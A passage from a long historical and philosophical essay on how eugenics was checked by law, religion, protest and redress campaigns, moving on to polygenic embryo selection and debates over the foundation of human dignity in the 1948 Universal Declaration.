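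The signatories replied that society had to change first, because nobody could compare the "intrinsic worth" of individuals while some were born into privilege and others into poverty. This was a serious objection to most existing eugenics, which had treated wages and social class as evidence of good or bad heredity. The signatories called for roughly equal opportunities, economic security for parents and an end to race prejudice.

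Yet they also had high hopes for selection. *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* quotes their prediction that the average person could be raised nearly to the level of the best now living "within a comparatively small number of generations," as far as genetics was concerned. Fisher, who did not sign, had proposed nothing so ambitious. The manifesto rejected the eugenicists' evidence about who was superior, but it still assumed that a fairer society could make valid comparisons of people's worth.

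### Did genetics end eugenics?

A popular account, especially in genetics textbooks, is that eugenics flourished while genetics was young and collapsed when the science improved. Kenneth Ludmerer's *Genetics and American Society* (1972) gave historical support to part of this account. Ludmerer called the slow pace of selection against recessive traits perhaps the "most biting" intellectual criticism of eugenic programs, and thought Penrose's work had made it much harder to justify sterilization as a simple cure for feeble-mindedness.

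Ludmerer also showed that many American geneticists who had once sympathized with the movement publicly turned against it. In 1927 Raymond Pearl, a former enthusiast, accused orthodox eugenicists of contradicting the best established facts of genetics when they preached that superior people would have superior children. Ludmerer argued that, besides the movement's scientific errors, geneticists objected to its racism and, in the 1930s, to its resemblance to Nazi policy.

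Paul, drawing partly on her work with Hamish Spencer, makes a strong case that advances in genetics did not play the central role. The timing is wrong, since the Hardy-Weinberg principle dates from 1908 and its consequences for eugenics were clear by 1917, but many countries passed sterilization laws in the 1930s. The people who made the relevant discoveries, including East, Punnett and Fisher, were eugenicists and remained so. The mathematics ruled out eliminating traits quickly, but not reducing them gradually. Herbert Jennings, a zoologist at Johns Hopkins University who did much to explain to the public how slowly selection works, still wrote that "every case saved is a gain."

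One of Ludmerer's sources, the geneticist L. C. Dunn, suggested that East and two other cautious eugenicists kept believing in eugenics because they had never worked out the mathematics of selection. This might be true of the other two, but East was the first to point out the problem of hidden carriers. Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics* notes that most geneticists knew by then that sterilization would have little effect on the frequency of feeble-mindedness, but still believed that affected people should not have children.

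Aylward and colleagues show that better genetics helped both sides of the eugenics debate. Fisher made sterilization look more effective by replacing Punnett's simple assumptions with more realistic ones about marriage. In 1918 he had introduced a way to divide the variation in a trait by cause, and used it to argue that environment played a small role. Decades later Penrose used the same methods, but accounted for the home that siblings share, and argued that environment played a larger role.

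The science counted against eugenic claims. Davenport's promise of success in one generation was false, and so was Goddard's single-gene theory. After Penrose's work, an informed person could no longer defend sterilization on those grounds, and critics had much better arguments than before. Brigham's retraction and Pearl's attack show that evidence influenced some experts.

But eugenicists who accepted the new findings and kept their conclusion were not necessarily irrational. The formula estimates how many cases a policy would prevent, not how many would justify sterilizing people. People who think the state has no right to sterilize anyone for the good of the population will reject the policy even if it works perfectly, while those who think "defective" people have no claim to become parents may accept it for a reduction of 2 percent. The calculation can change the minds only of people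 who weigh the harm against the benefit, and Fisher and Jennings thought even a modest benefit was enough.

Paul describes how people's understanding of the Hardy-Weinberg principle changed. In the 1920s, most people who thought about it saw it as a reason to extend eugenics to carriers. By the 1970s, it seemed to prove that eugenics was futile. The mathematics was the same, but people had come to value individual rights much more highly.

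She also points out weaknesses in her argument. She studied mainly famous geneticists, whose opinions may not have been typical of doctors, social workers or the public. The historian Nils Roll-Hansen has argued that scientific discoveries can be slow to affect practice, so the gap between 1917 and the decline of eugenics does not rule out a delayed effect. The spread of sterilization laws is also an uncertain measure of belief in heredity, because many of their supporters did not care whether feeble-mindedness was inherited. They thought that institutions cost too much and that people with mental disabilities made bad parents, and Penrose's 1,280 cases gave them no reason to change their minds about either.

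## How law, politics, religion and protest checked eugenics

Most of the people who stopped or slowed eugenic programs were politicians, judges, clergy, patients and patients' families, and their main objections did not depend on how heredity works.

### The House of Commons in July 1931

On July 21, 1931, Archibald Church, a Labour MP, asked the House of Commons for leave to introduce the Eugenics Society's bill to legalize the voluntary sterilization of "mental defectives." According to Hansard, the official record of debates, he promised that each sterilization would require four consents: from the patient; from a spouse, parent or guardian; from the Board of Control, which supervised institutions; and from a judicial authority such as a bench of magistrates. Church then undermined these assurances by saying that in his opinion the bill was "merely a first step" towards compulsory sterilization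 of the unfit.

Hyacinth Morgan, a doctor and another Labour MP, replied that this was legislation against the working class. He blamed much mental deficiency on hunger, infection and bad midwifery. He also remarked that no expert had proposed sterilizing Europe's royal families, although hemophilia ran in them. He thought a child of ten could not consent to lifelong sterility and doubted that a guardian had the right to consent on the child's behalf. He warned that once the state could maim people for the good of others, whoever held power could keep widening the definition of deficiency.

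The House refused leave to introduce the bill by 167 votes to 89. Aylward and McGuire count 130 Labour members among the 167, and identify consent and class as the main objections. Religion mattered too, since Morgan and his fellow teller, David Logan, were Catholics, and Morgan called the bill anti-Christian. But Labour was not united, and Ellen Wilkinson, one of its best-known left-wingers, voted for the bill.

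Morgan predicted that if doctors sterilized the people concerned and released them, they would spread disease and endanger women and children, so he recommended segregation instead. He did not argue that they were anyone's equals. The vote saved them from surgery but left the 1913 Mental Deficiency Act in force, so officials could still lock them up indefinitely.

The campaign also continued after the vote. In January 1934 a government committee unanimously recommended legalizing voluntary sterilization, and Hansard (1934) records a supporter telling the Commons that newspapers of every party had welcomed its report. The debate ran out of time, and the same member tried again in 1937, but no government ever introduced a bill.

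### Mr. H and the letters to the Eugenics Society

After the defeat, the Society's general secretary, Carlos Blacker, wanted to publicize the case of someone whose consent nobody could doubt. He already had candidates, because members of the public had been writing to ask for the operation. Aylward and McGuire found 47 such inquiries from 1930 to 1936. Nine came from people who considered themselves disabled and did not want to pass on a condition. Others wanted reliable birth control, or feared an illness in the family. A Mrs. S had lived apart from her husband for eight years to avoid having children, but Blacker told her she did not qualify unless she herself had a disability or ailment.

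Mr. H, a working man, was born with deformities of his hands and feet. His first five children did not share them, but the sixth did. He wrote to the Society in late 1930, and members of its council paid for a surgeon to sterilize him privately in February 1931. Blacker later drafted a letter for him to send to the newspapers, with the complaint that only the rich could afford this operation. The Week-End Review printed it in May 1932, and the Society handed out copies for the rest of the decade.

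Mr. H had asked for the operation and said he supported the Society's aims, so he was not simply a victim or dupe. But his case did not answer Morgan's objection. The 1931 bill was for people certified as mentally deficient, and Blacker found Mr. H useful because he was not one of them.

### Chesterton and the Catholic Church

The English writer G. K. Chesterton began attacking eugenics before the First World War, when Parliament was debating the bill that became the Mental Deficiency Act. He called it a bill for "incarcerating as madmen those whom no doctor will consent to call mad," in a passage quoted by The Spectator (1922). The government made one concession to critics, dropping a clause that would have made it a crime to marry a "defective." Josiah Wedgwood, a Liberal MP and descendant of the abolitionist potter of the same name, then delayed the revised bill with scores of amendments,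 but only three members voted against it at the end.

In *Eugenics and Other Evils*, Chesterton (1922) defined eugenics as some people controlling the marriages of others, and probably the few controlling those of the many. He argued that a man knows what he owes his wife, but cannot know enough about children not yet conceived to set that duty aside for their sake. People have long honored men who married their fiancées after illness had ruined their looks and health, and he thought a consistent eugenicist would have to honor those who broke the engagement instead. He also warned reformers who promised to be moderate that they could not control a law once they had passed it. This argument would apply to a sterilization law even if the theory of heredity behind it had been correct. Chesterton's sympathy had limits, and the same book contains jokes about Black and disabled people.

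Pope Pius XI condemned compulsory sterilization in *Casti Connubii* (1930), a letter to bishops about marriage. He wrote that "public magistrates have no direct power over the bodies of their subjects" where there is no crime. He reasoned that the family is more sacred than the state and that people are born for heaven and eternity. Darwin's theory had not refuted this belief, so Catholics who held it did not need a new standard of human worth from biology.

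The pope's letter accepted advice to couples about having healthy children, and Lepicard (1998), in *Eugenics and Roman Catholicism*, points out that it did not condemn "positive" eugenics, which encourages some people to have more children. A stricter Vatican decree of March 1931 condemned eugenic theory, both positive and negative.

Catholics in the United States acted on this teaching politically. Rensing (2016), reviewing Sharon Leon's history *An Image of God*, describes how the National Catholic Welfare Conference coordinated opposition to sterilization bills in several states, and how Catholics won a number of legislative fights against eugenicists. They also petitioned the Supreme Court unsuccessfully to rehear Carrie Buck's case. In France, the historian William Schneider counts the pope's letter among the causes of a turning point for eugenics in the 1930s, though he gives more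 weight to the Depression and Hitler's rise.

Germany passed its sterilization law despite having millions of Catholics. Hitler's cabinet approved the law and a treaty with the Vatican on the same day, July 14, 1933, but delayed publishing the law until both sides had signed the treaty. Other churches were divided. The Evening Post's *Mental Defective* (1931) reported that Ernest Barnes, the Anglican bishop of Birmingham and a prominent defender of evolution, supported Church's bill.

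Rensing objects to praising American Catholics too warmly as defenders of bodily integrity, because they also campaigned against birth control. The papal encyclical *Casti Connubii* forbade contraception, denied that husbands and wives were equal, and ruled out voluntary sterilization except where a person's health required it. Its rules would have forbidden the operations performed by Indiana's surgeons and also the one Mr. H wanted.

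### *Skinner v. Oklahoma* and its limits

In 1935 Oklahoma passed a law to sterilize people convicted three times of felonies "involving moral turpitude." Jack Skinner had stolen chickens once and committed armed robbery twice. When the state chose him as a test case, other prisoners helped pay his lawyers because many of them faced sterilization next. The jury had to decide only whether a vasectomy would damage his general health.

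Skinner won in the U.S. Supreme Court on June 1, 1942, in *Skinner v. Oklahoma*. Justice William O. Douglas pointed out that the law exempted embezzlers. A stranger who took more than $20 from a shop's till three times could be sterilized, but a clerk who took the same money could not, however often he did it. Nobody had shown that the inheritance of criminal traits followed this legal distinction. Douglas called marriage and procreation basic civil rights, and warned that in reckless hands the power to sterilize could make races or types disappear.

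But the Court objected only to the unequal treatment, and Douglas said he was not reexamining the extent of the states' power. In principle, Oklahoma could have met his objection by sterilizing embezzlers too. Chief Justice Harlan Stone saw this problem and objected instead that Skinner had never had a chance to show that his criminal tendencies were not hereditary. Stone still cited the 1927 ruling against Buck and accepted that a state could sterilize someone after a proper inquiry.

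The decision therefore helped convicts much more than patients. Lombardo notes in *Eugenic Sterilization Laws* that American institutions kept sterilizing people until the mid-1970s and that the Court has never overruled *Buck v. Bell*.

### The geneticists' vote at Down House

British geneticists had a chance to speak out as a profession in 1934. That May, The Times quoted a Nazi official who defined a Jew as anyone with more than 10 percent "Jewish blood." E. C. Richardson, a rabbit breeder who belonged to the Genetical Society, wrote to its president, J. B. S. Haldane, that inheritance does not work by percentages of blood and that the Society should say so publicly. Haldane had already spoken out against the Nazis himself, but he feared that a protest would split the Society and do more harm than good.

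Richardson nevertheless proposed letting the Society's committee comment on scientific questions about heredity raised in the press. The members met on June 30 at Down House, Darwin's old home, and rejected the motion by ten votes to five. Aylward and colleagues conclude that the Society did not speak up when its authority might have made a difference.

A letter from a small British society would hardly have changed German policy, but it might have mattered more in Britain. Redcliffe Salaman, a Jewish potato geneticist who seconded the motion, had complained in 1930 that geneticists kept aloof from public debate. He feared that their silence let eugenicists speak as if all geneticists agreed with them.

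### Von Galen's sermon

When the German government began killing psychiatric patients, some people objected. Lothar Kreyssig, a judge in Brandenburg, noticed that people under his court's guardianship were dying, and in 1940 he accused one of the program's leaders of murder. The justice ministry forced him to retire. Several bishops sent private protests. In February 1941, residents of Absberg, a small Bavarian town, gathered and wept in the street as staff put patients on buses.

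On August 3, 1941, Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, told his congregation that officials were taking patients away to be killed, and that he had reported this to the authorities as murder under the German criminal code. He appealed to the commandment against killing, and then to his listeners' own interests. If the state could kill people for being unproductive, he said, nobody would be safe in old age, and soldiers who came home disabled would not be safe either.

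People copied the sermon by hand and passed it on, and British aircraft dropped it as a leaflet. Some Nazi officials wanted to hang the bishop, but Joseph Goebbels feared that the regime would then lose the support of the whole region during the war. Less prominent people had no such protection, and in 1943 the authorities beheaded three Catholic priests and a Lutheran pastor who had circulated von Galen's sermons in Lübeck.

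Hitler ordered a halt to the gassing of adult patients three weeks after the sermon. Public anger probably contributed to his decision, but historians disagree about how much. The program had already reached its original target, and many of its staff soon went to occupied Poland to help run the death camps. Hospitals kept killing children and adults in less conspicuous ways, and most of the victims in Germany may have died after the halt. Von Galen did not publicly protest when the regime deported Münster's Jews that December.

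### The doctors' trial

The Allied victory stopped the killings. From December 1946 to August 1947, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried 23 people, 20 of them doctors, mostly for experiments on concentration camp prisoners. The judges convicted 16 and sentenced seven to death, including Karl Brandt and Viktor Brack, two organizers of the T4 program. They also set out ten principles for experiments on human beings, now called the Nuremberg Code, the first of which requires the subject's voluntary consent.

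The trial did much less to check eugenics. The tribunal dealt with crimes against foreigners, and its judges declined to decide whether a state could impose euthanasia on its own citizens. The charges covered experiments in mass sterilization by X-ray, but not the German sterilization law of 1933. Brandt's defense submitted extracts from a book by the American eugenicist Madison Grant to show that such ideas were not unique to Germany.

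Many experts kept their standing. In 1948 R. A. Fisher wrote a reference for Otmar von Verschuer, a geneticist who had worked with the Nazis. Aylward and colleagues quote Fisher's opinion that the Nazis had "sincerely wished to benefit the German racial stock." In 1951 Verschuer became a professor of human genetics in Münster, von Galen's city. West Germany excluded most sterilized people from its compensation law for victims of Nazi persecution and first offered them a single payment of 5,000 marks in 1980. The German parliament annulled the sterilization orders in 1998 but did not recognize these people as victims of Nazi persecution until January 2025.

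### Sterilization and redress after 1945

Democratic governments continued to sterilize people for decades after the trial. Japan passed its Eugenic Protection Law in 1948, the year the Americans hanged Brandt. In 1953 its health ministry told doctors that they could restrain, anesthetize or deceive patients who resisted sterilization.

| Place | Main period | People sterilized | Main payment to survivors |
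|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1909–1979 | About 20,000 | $35,000, from 2022 |
| North Carolina | 1929 to the 1970s | About 7,600 | About $45,000, from 2014 |
| Alberta | 1928–1972 | About 2,800 | Court award in 1996, then settlements |
| Sweden | 1935–1975 | About 63,000, many of them willingly | 175,000 kronor, from 1999 |
| Japan | 1948–1996 | About 25,000, some 16,500 without consent | 15 million yen, from 2025 |

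Survivors and journalists were mainly responsible for obtaining redress. Leilani Muir entered an Alberta institution for "mental defectives" at ten. When she was fourteen, surgeons sterilized her and told her they were removing her appendix. A later test showed that her intelligence was normal. She sued the province and in 1996 won about 740,000 Canadian dollars. Two years later the Alberta government introduced a bill to cap payments to other survivors and override their constitutional rights, but withdrew it within about a day because of public outrage. It eventually settled with hundreds of people.

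Swedish officials had pressured many women to be sterilized by making it a condition of leaving an institution or having an abortion. The policy was no secret, but few Swedes considered it an injustice until Maciej Zaremba wrote about it in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* in 1997. Two years later, parliament agreed to pay compensation.

In 1973, a clinic in Alabama sterilized two Black sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, aged 14 and 12. Their mother, who could not read, had signed the consent form with an X. Their lawsuit helped bring about federal rules that require a waiting period and forbid using federal money to sterilize minors. Even so, a state audit in 2014 found that California had sterilized 144 women in its prisons over eight years, at least 39 of them without lawful consent.

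In Japan, disabled activists had campaigned for years before the government repealed the eugenic parts of its law in 1996. The government still refused compensation, arguing that the operations had been legal. In 2018 a woman sterilized at 15 brought the first of a series of lawsuits, and the next year the Diet, Japan's parliament, offered survivors 3.2 million yen each. On July 3, 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that the sterilization provisions had been unconstitutional from the beginning. The government argued that the plaintiffs had missed a 20-year deadline, but the court found that applying it would be extremely unjust. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida apologized to survivors in person two weeks later. In October, when most of the victims had already died, the Diet raised the payment to 15 million yen, about $100,000, with 5 million for spouses.

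### The disability rights movement

Disabled people also challenged the assumptions behind these laws. *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education* (Houtz and Mueller, 2025) describes how activists and scholars developed the social model of disability, which Mike Oliver named in 1983. The model distinguishes an impairment, such as being unable to walk, from the disadvantages that other people create, for example by building a library with steps and no ramp. This distinction undermined the habit of treating a disabled person's difficulties as proof of a defective life, although some difficulties, such as chronic pain, would exist in any society.

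The movement also influenced international law. Disabled people's organizations helped draft the 2006 United Nations disability convention, which requires governments to ensure that disabled people keep their fertility on an equal basis with others.

Medicine had meanwhile found other ways to influence who is born. The geneticist Sheldon Reed introduced the term "genetic counseling" in 1947 for work he hoped would have no eugenic connotations. Genetic counselors later made the patient's free choice their guiding principle, partly to distance themselves from state eugenics. But supporters of prenatal testing also argued from the start that it would save public money, much as supporters of sterilization had.

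### Choosing embryos by genetic score

Couples who use in vitro fertilization can now have their embryos ranked by polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants on a disease or trait. By 2025 several American companies were selling this service. Orchid charged about $2,500 per embryo and focused on disease. Nucleus Genomics charged about $6,000 and included height and IQ. Herasight charged up to $50,000 and also predicted IQ.

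The expected advantage of the top-scoring embryo over the average embryo from the same parents is roughly

gain = *i* × *r* × *s* / √2

where *s* is the standard deviation of the trait, *r* is the correlation between the score and the trait, and *i* is how far the best of the group should stand above its average, in standard deviations. For five embryos *i* is about 1.16, and for ten about 1.54. The division by √2 is needed because siblings' scores vary only about half as much, in variance, as those of unrelated people.

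IQ has a standard deviation of 15. If *r* is 0.4, choosing the top-scoring embryo should raise IQ by an average of about 5 points with five embryos and 6.5 with ten. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points, using the weaker scores available then. Even with an average gain of 5 points, the result for any one child would be uncertain, because siblings differ so much for other reasons. The chosen child would have about a 70 percent chance of scoring above the average expected for the couple's children, compared with 50 percent if the embryo were picked at random.

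These figures may be too high. Scores often predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, because they partly reflect the homes that families provide. The same problem affected Karl Pearson's study of brothers. Scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestors came from outside Europe. A large relative reduction in disease risk can be a small absolute one. If choosing an embryo halves the risk of an illness that affects 1 person in 100, about 200 couples would have to use the test to prevent one case.

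Defenders of such choices think they are fundamentally different from eugenics, because nobody loses the ability to have children and parents usually want a healthy child rather than a better population. In a 2004 book, the philosopher Nicholas Agar accepted the name "liberal eugenics" but argued that the old movement went wrong by letting the state impose a single ideal, whereas parents can follow their own. Julian Savulescu had gone further in 2001, arguing that parents have a moral reason to select the child who can expect the best life, though he did not want the law to force them to do so.

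Critics reply that choices can be free in law but not in practice. If most wealthy couples screen, others may feel irresponsible for refusing, and insurers may ask why they should pay for a child whose condition the parents could have avoided. Many private decisions could then have the effect that eugenicists wanted from the state. Companies also decide which traits parents can screen for. Scores for intelligence depend heavily on data about how long people stayed in school, which is a proxy for ability, as reputation was for Francis Galton.

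Disability scholars add the expressivist objection, that selecting against a trait expresses a low opinion of the people who have it. Houtz and Mueller report mixed evidence on what disabled people think about prenatal testing. A 2018 study found that those who identified more strongly with their disability viewed selective termination more negatively, but other studies found general support for prenatal diagnosis. Parents can want to spare a child an illness without thinking that sick people matter less, just as a doctor can cure patients without looking down on them. This defense of selection is more convincing when parents want to avoid a painful disease than when they want a few more points of IQ.

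The absence of force matters morally, and it removes most of what Morgan and Douglas objected to. But their victories offer little protection here because they restrained governments rather than markets. No federal law in the United States limits the traits that parents may select for, although the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in 2025 that polygenic screening was not ready for clinical use. Britain allows clinics to test embryos only for serious conditions approved by its regulator, and choosing by polygenic score is illegal. In December 2025 The Guardian reported that some couples at British clinics had got around this rule by using data protection law to obtain their embryos' genetic data and sending it to Herasight in the United States, which ranked the embryos.

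## Human dignity after 1945 without an agreed foundation

Laws and court rulings restrained particular eugenic programs, and after the Second World War governments also agreed on a general statement of the value that these programs had denied. On December 10, 1948, the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with 8 abstentions. According to Article 1, "all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights." The delegates gave no reason for believing this, because they could not agree on one and most thought it better not to try.

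The drafters of the Universal Declaration came closest in the preamble to giving human dignity a foundation. In *The View of the Past in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, De Baets (2026) examines the two passages in the preamble that look back on history, one about barbarism and one about rebellion. The drafters wrote that contempt for human rights had led to "barbarous acts which have outraged the conscience of mankind," and warned that people without legal protection may have to rebel. These are good reasons for governments to protect rights, but they do not show that people have equal worth. The risk of rebellion, for example, gives a government no reason to spare psychiatric patients if it could kill them without causing a revolt.

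### How reason and conscience entered Article 1

In June 1947 the French jurist René Cassin wrote a version of Article 1 that linked equal dignity to kinship, calling all men "members of one family." A working group of four delegates then added that people are endowed with reason. The records do not show who suggested this, but *Charles Malik, his idea of 'reason'* (Pallares-Yabur, 2022) argues plausibly that it was Charles Malik of Lebanon, a philosopher who drew on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas.

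The Chinese delegate, the philosopher P. C. Chang, thought that reason was not enough. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 8th meeting* (1947), he asked for an idea that translates literally from Chinese as "two-man-mindedness," and offered "sympathy" as an English equivalent. He meant *ren*, a Confucian virtue. The committee settled on "conscience," which is a poor translation because *ren* concerns how people treat one another, while someone living entirely alone can have a conscience.

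At the same meeting, Cassin said that the humblest people of the most different races share a spark that distinguishes them from animals. Malik later defended the words "reason and conscience" on similar grounds. The drafters thus kept one part of the pre-Darwinian case for human worth, the claim that humans have a special kind of mind.

In December 1947 Cassin and Carlos Romulo of the Philippines proposed that human beings have reason and conscience "by nature." Malik later said that Romulo meant the phrase to refer to Christian natural law, the doctrine that people can learn how to live from human nature as God made it.

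### God and nature in the debates of October 1948

The General Assembly's Third Committee, in which every member state had a seat, debated the draft in Paris, with Malik as chair. Brazil wanted Article 1 to include the statement that human beings were "created in the image and likeness of God." In an amendment to the United Nations' *Draft International Declaration of Human Rights* (1948), the Netherlands proposed that the preamble refer to "man's divine origin and immortal destiny." Belgium moved to delete "by nature" because the phrase was ambiguous and could lead to long philosophical arguments.

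Chang supported Belgium. According to the United Nations (1948) summary of his October 7 speech, he argued that a declaration meant for everyone should not raise theological questions, and reminded the committee that China's people were a large part of humanity and had different traditions from the Christian West. He said that Chinese ethics attached the greatest importance to good manners, but that he would not ask for the declaration to mention them, and he hoped his colleagues would show the same consideration.

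Time reported that the Soviet Union, Britain, China and India objected to Brazil's proposal. The United Nations (1948) recorded that on October 11 the French delegate Salomon Grumbach quoted the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who thought nations should try to agree on human rights but not on where those rights come from. Grumbach added that such practical agreement had kept French leaders united during the German occupation. Brazil then withdrew its amendment, and the Netherlands later withdrew its own, so the committee never voted on whether to mention God. It did vote to delete the reference to nature, by 26 votes to 4 with 9 abstentions, according to National History Day's *The Origin of Human Rights*.

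Karim Azkoul of Lebanon made the best argument for keeping "by nature." He said that if people had reason and conscience by chance, someone could claim that their right to freedom was also accidental. If society had made them what they are, he added, their freedom would have to give way to the social order.

His worry about chance is the one Darwin's theory had raised. It does not affect an argument like Immanuel Kant's, which does not depend on how people acquired the ability to reason.

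Azkoul's worry about society is more serious, because a state that grants people their worth can also take it away. The drafters guarded against this in the preamble by calling dignity "inherent" and rights "inalienable." *P.C. Chang and Charles Malik* (Roth, 2023) explains that Chang wanted to leave out these words too, but failed. The drafters therefore allowed the ground of human worth to be God, reason, sympathy or anything else except the state.

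Azkoul also proposed saying that human beings are free and equal *since* they have reason and conscience. Under that wording, anyone without reason would have had no obvious claim to equality. The final text states equal dignity in a separate sentence. The next sentence combines reason and conscience with the duty to act in a spirit of brotherhood, so a reader can take it to describe the people who owe this duty rather than everyone to whom they owe it.

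Some delegates doubted that human beings are equal. The United Nations' *Recapitulation of amendments to article 1 of the draft Declaration* (1948) lists Iraq's proposal to say that they "should be" free and equal. Grumbach replied that everyone knew inequality existed, and that the article affirmed a right people have from birth. On his reading, no discovery about heredity could refute Article 1, because it is not about how strong, clever or healthy anyone is.

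### Maritain and the UNESCO survey

In 1947 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, asked about 150 thinkers what human rights rest on and received several dozen replies. Mohandas Gandhi wrote that people earn their rights by doing their duty. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce thought the theory of natural rights was no longer tenable. The committee that studied the replies concluded that people with very different philosophies could still accept a common list of rights.

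Julian Huxley, UNESCO's director, had looked for a moral standard in evolution. In a 1946 pamphlet he proposed that the agency adopt an evolutionary philosophy and have the "eugenic problem" examined with great care. UNESCO published the pamphlet only as his personal opinion.

In his introduction to a collection of the replies, published in 1949, Maritain recalled a meeting at which someone was amazed that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They answered that they agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why." Maritain himself believed in natural law and considered rational justifications indispensable, but he thought they were powerless to bring about agreement.

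The survey was less influential than this story suggests. The UN's Commission on Human Rights had not asked for it and voted not to circulate UNESCO's report to the member states. The anthropologist Mark Goodale, who republished the replies in 2018, showed that most came from Europe and North America, so they are weak evidence that all the world's philosophies support the same rights. But Maritain's remark fairly describes what the delegates did in Paris.

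### What an open ground can and cannot do

The delegates agreed on a value without agreeing on its basis. This is Abram Demski's option of keeping the same values on a new basis, except that each country could choose its own. The main advantage is that the value doesn't depend on any single theory. If a Brazilian delegate had lost his faith in 1949, he could still have accepted Article 1 for Chang's reason or Cassin's.

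The disadvantage of agreeing on words without agreeing on their foundation is that people may disagree about what the words require. Maritain compared this to playing different music on the same keyboard. Sweden voted for the Declaration but continued sterilizing people until 1975. Article 16 gives men and women the right to marry and found a family without limits based on race, nationality or religion, but does not list disability. An earlier draft by Latin American jurists, which Chile had submitted, expressly extended the right to life to incurable patients and to people classed as imbeciles or insane, but the delegates replaced this wording with "everyone."

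A fixed value can still be useful long after people have failed to act on it. Japan's 1947 constitution requires that all people be respected as individuals. The Diet passed the Eugenic Protection Law the next year, apparently without seeing a conflict. In 2024 the Supreme Court struck down the law's sterilization provisions, partly because they violated that clause of the constitution.

### The UNESCO statements on race

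UNESCO also tried to settle what science could show about human equality. Its first panel on race had eight scholars, most of them social scientists, and the anthropologist Ashley Montagu was the main author of its statement. In July 1950 the panel declared that race was less a biological phenomenon than a social myth, and that there was no proof that human groups differed in inborn mental characteristics. It also claimed that biology supported the ethic of universal brotherhood, because human beings are born with drives toward cooperation.

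Many geneticists and physical anthropologists objected that UNESCO had hardly consulted their fields, that the panel had confused racism with the biological study of human variation, and that nobody had demonstrated an inborn drive toward brotherhood. UNESCO therefore called a second panel in 1951, mostly of such specialists, including J. B. S. Haldane. They dropped the claims that race was a social myth and that humans are born with drives toward cooperation. They found no basis for believing that groups differ in their inborn capacity for intellectual and emotional development, but conceded that some capacities might be more common in one group than in another. They added that such capacities vary at least as much within a group as between groups.

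The critics were right about brotherhood, because the first panel had made Herbert Spencer's kind of argument for a kinder conclusion. If biologists had found that people are born with drives toward conflict, the same reasoning would have supported war. But both panels also wrote that equality as an ethical principle does not depend on whether people are equal in endowment. This was the most important sentence in either statement, because it meant that people could defend equality while scientists still disagreed.

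When UNESCO asked other scientists to comment on the second statement, R. A. Fisher replied that there was a firm basis for believing that human groups differ in their inborn intellectual and emotional capacities, since they undoubtedly differ in a very large number of genes. This does not follow, because any two unrelated families also differ in many genes, and the number of differences does not show which family is cleverer, or whether either is.

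Fisher did not conclude that some groups deserved less. He thought the practical problem was how to "share the resources of this planet amicably" with people of a materially different nature, and that well-meant efforts to minimize the differences obscured this problem. Someone who believed Fisher's biology could therefore still accept Article 1. But people who believe a group is less able have often treated it worse, so correcting the biology was also worthwhile.

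### Reason, rank and consensus

Philosophers and judges have kept looking for a foundation for human dignity. Any of the main proposals can explain why Virginia wronged Carrie Buck, who could think and choose like anyone else. A harder test for them is someone like Sesha Kittay, the daughter of the American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay. Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, cannot speak, and needs help with almost everything. Her mother says she loves music and the people close to her.

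Kant's account of dignity requires the ability to act on moral principles, which Sesha does not appear to have. The American philosopher Allen Wood argued in 1998 that respect for reason also requires respect for beings who have only parts of it, such as children. Sesha's preferences and attachments would then count. But Wood accepted that many animals have them too, so his argument does not explain why her claim to respect should equal that of a person who can reason.

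German courts have avoided this difficulty by going beyond Kant. The West German constitution of 1949 opens with the principle that human dignity is inviolable, and judges often explain it with the Kantian idea that the state must not treat a person as a mere object. In 1975 the Constitutional Court ruled that all human life has dignity, whether or not its bearer is aware of that dignity. The ruling covers Sesha, but the judges derived her protection from a constitution written in reaction to Nazi crimes, not from reason.

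Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, gave a different account in lectures published as *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012). "Dignity" once meant the standing of a bishop or a nobleman. Waldron argued that modern law extended this standing to everyone instead of abolishing it, so that each person now has a right to the respectful treatment that only the nobility could once expect. French executioners, for example, beheaded noblemen and hanged commoners until the Revolution made beheading the method for everyone sentenced to death.

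Protection from beatings is worth having even if everyone else has it too, which is one reply to the objection that if everyone is a duke, then nobody is. Rank also seems to suit severely disabled people, because it does not depend on ability, and even a baby can inherit a dukedom. It is harder to explain why everyone should have the rank. In *One Another's Equals* (2017), Waldron appealed partly to capacities such as reason and moral agency. He argued that profoundly disabled people share the human potential for these, even though misfortune has prevented them from developing it. But if someone's disability is genetic and began at conception, it is hard to say what potential she had without appealing to what human beings normally become.

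The American philosopher John Rawls thought that a diverse society could do without a shared foundation. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he described an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. This is more stable than a truce, which either side will break once it is strong enough to win. Chang's approach closely resembles this idea, and Roth compares the two.

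Rawls's own theory does badly on the test. He pictured citizens as cooperating members of society over a complete life, and postponed the question of people whose disabilities are too severe for that. Eva Kittay and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that this leaves out the people who most need justice. An overlapping consensus does not require this picture, and the delegates in Paris agreed on a text about "all human beings." Christians can include Sesha because she bears God's image, and Confucians because they owe her sympathy.

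Consensus alone does not guarantee justice. In the 1920s and 1930s, conservatives, liberals and socialists supported sterilization for different reasons, some of them moral. Rawls could answer that only reasonable doctrines count, and that a reasonable doctrine treats citizens as free and equal. This excludes the eugenicists, but only because equality is already a premise.

Kittay herself proposes that every human being is some mother's child, and that denying the child's worth also wrongs whoever has cared for the child. Chang might have liked this argument, since it begins with a relationship. He also had an intellectually disabled daughter, Ming Ming, and Roth wonders whether this influenced his views on the right to education. But the argument is weakest for people whom nobody loved or visited, and many of the patients whom the Nazis killed had spent years alone in institutions.

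### Is dignity an empty word?

In 2003 the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin published an editorial called "Dignity Is a Useless Concept" in the British Medical Journal. She argued that in medical ethics the word means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy, and that writers who claim it means something else use it as a slogan. She thought, for example, that objections to medical students practicing procedures on the newly dead were really about the relatives' feelings, since a corpse has no autonomy to respect.

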